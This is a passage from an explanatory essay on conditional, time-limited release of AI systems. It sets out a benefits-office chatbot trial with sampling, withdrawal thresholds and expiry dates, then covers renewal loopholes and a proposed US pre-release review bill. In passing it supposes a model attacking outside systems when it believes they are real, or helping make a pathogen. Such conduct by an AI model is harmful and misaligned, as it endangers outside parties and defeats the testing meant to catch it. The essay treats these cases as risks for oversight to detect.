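| Signals | Caseworkers read 20 randomly chosen conversations each working day, by the end of the next one. They also call 20 claimants a week to ask what they understood. |
| Withdrawal thresholds | The chatbot goes offline the same day after one wrong answer that could cost someone money or a home, or three misleading answers in a week's sample of 100. |
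| Authority | The head of appeals or her deputy, both named in the plan, can take it offline without asking anyone. Neither is responsible for the launch. |
| Repair | The office keeps contact details, calls everyone affected within two working days and accepts their late appeals. It sets aside €50,000 for losses. |
| End date | The outside firm reports by the end of week six. Access ends that day unless the results meet a standard that the office fixed beforehand. |

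Under this plan, the wrong deadline in the first version of the chatbot would have done much less damage. About 40 people would have used it on the first day, and a caseworker would probably have noticed the error by the second. Everyone who got the wrong date would still have had well over a week to appeal. The promise to accept late appeals is a further safeguard, but the office must check before launch that the law allows it.

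The thresholds are a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose the office can accept misleading wording in 1% of conversations. At that rate, the sample still has an 8% chance of reaching the threshold of three cases in any week, and about a 39% chance of reaching it at least once in six weeks. If the true rate is 5%, the sample will reach the threshold in 88% of weeks. The office can tolerate the false alarms because claimants can telephone while the chatbot is offline. A hospital that had dismissed its night staff and relied on a similar system could not tolerate them, and would need either a higher threshold or a better fallback.

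Random checks also miss rare faults. Reading 600 conversations over six weeks gives only a 45% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000, while the outside firm's 3,000 answers give a 95% chance if they resemble real use. Monitoring the trial therefore doesn't replace the missing test.

The developer of a general-purpose model could use the same plan with different signals. For example, a single unauthorised attack on an outside system might be enough to suspend access. But the plan works only if the signal appears before the harm becomes unacceptable. If the first sign that a model can help make a pathogen is an outbreak, no threshold can make the plan defensible, because withdrawing the model comes too late. The developer has to finish testing for that ability before release, or adopt safeguards strong enough for the worst result those tests could produce.

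### When a temporary release becomes permanent

Critics of conditional release reasonably object that temporary permission tends to become permanent. Drug companies often ran legally required confirmatory trials late. Managers at the benefits office will see that 1,200 claimants have used the chatbot without a complaint and may wonder why they are still paying an outside firm. By then some claimants will rely on the chatbot, so ending access will look riskier than continuing it.

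Automatic expiry partly answers this objection because access ends unless the developer produces the missing results. A critic or regulator no longer has to show that it should end. The European Union uses a version of this for medicines it authorises on incomplete evidence. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it.

Renewal can become a formality, though. Britain's income tax legally expires every April, and Parliament renews it every year. An expiry date is useful only if renewal requires new evidence. The plan could allow one two-week extension, for a reason outside the office's control, and keep the limit of 200 claimants a week until the tests are finished. The limit also makes it more believable that the office will end access on the expiry date, because it would be cutting off only a few hundred people, who could still use the telephone line. When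 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had far more users, paying customers protested, and within about a day the company promised to restore it for them.

Fast product cycles create another loophole. If permission for a model expires after 90 days and the developer replaces the model after 75, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the developer may never have to run the missing test. The deadline for answering an open question should therefore carry over to the next model. If nobody has established whether a model attacks outside systems when it believes they are real, the developer should have only the remaining 15 days to test its successor, unless it can show that the question no longer applies.

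Temporary restrictions can also become permanent. OpenAI accepted the Sol preview as a short-term step but argued that government control over early access shouldn't become the long-term default, because such control keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is fair. A government that asks for a limited release should also set an end date and specify which results would lift the limit.

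MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill before Congress that was introduced in November 2026. The bill would require developers to submit the most powerful models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, which is the opposite of automatic expiry.

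This rule protects developers from an understaffed or slow agency, and without it a government could block a model indefinitely by never finishing its review. But it also makes the models that are hardest to evaluate the most likely to be released without a finished review. A fairer rule would depend on who caused the delay. If the developer is late with its own tests or withholds information the agency needs, access should end or never begin. If the agency is late, the developer should be able to offer the model to a limited group, under a plan like the benefits office's, while the agency finishes.
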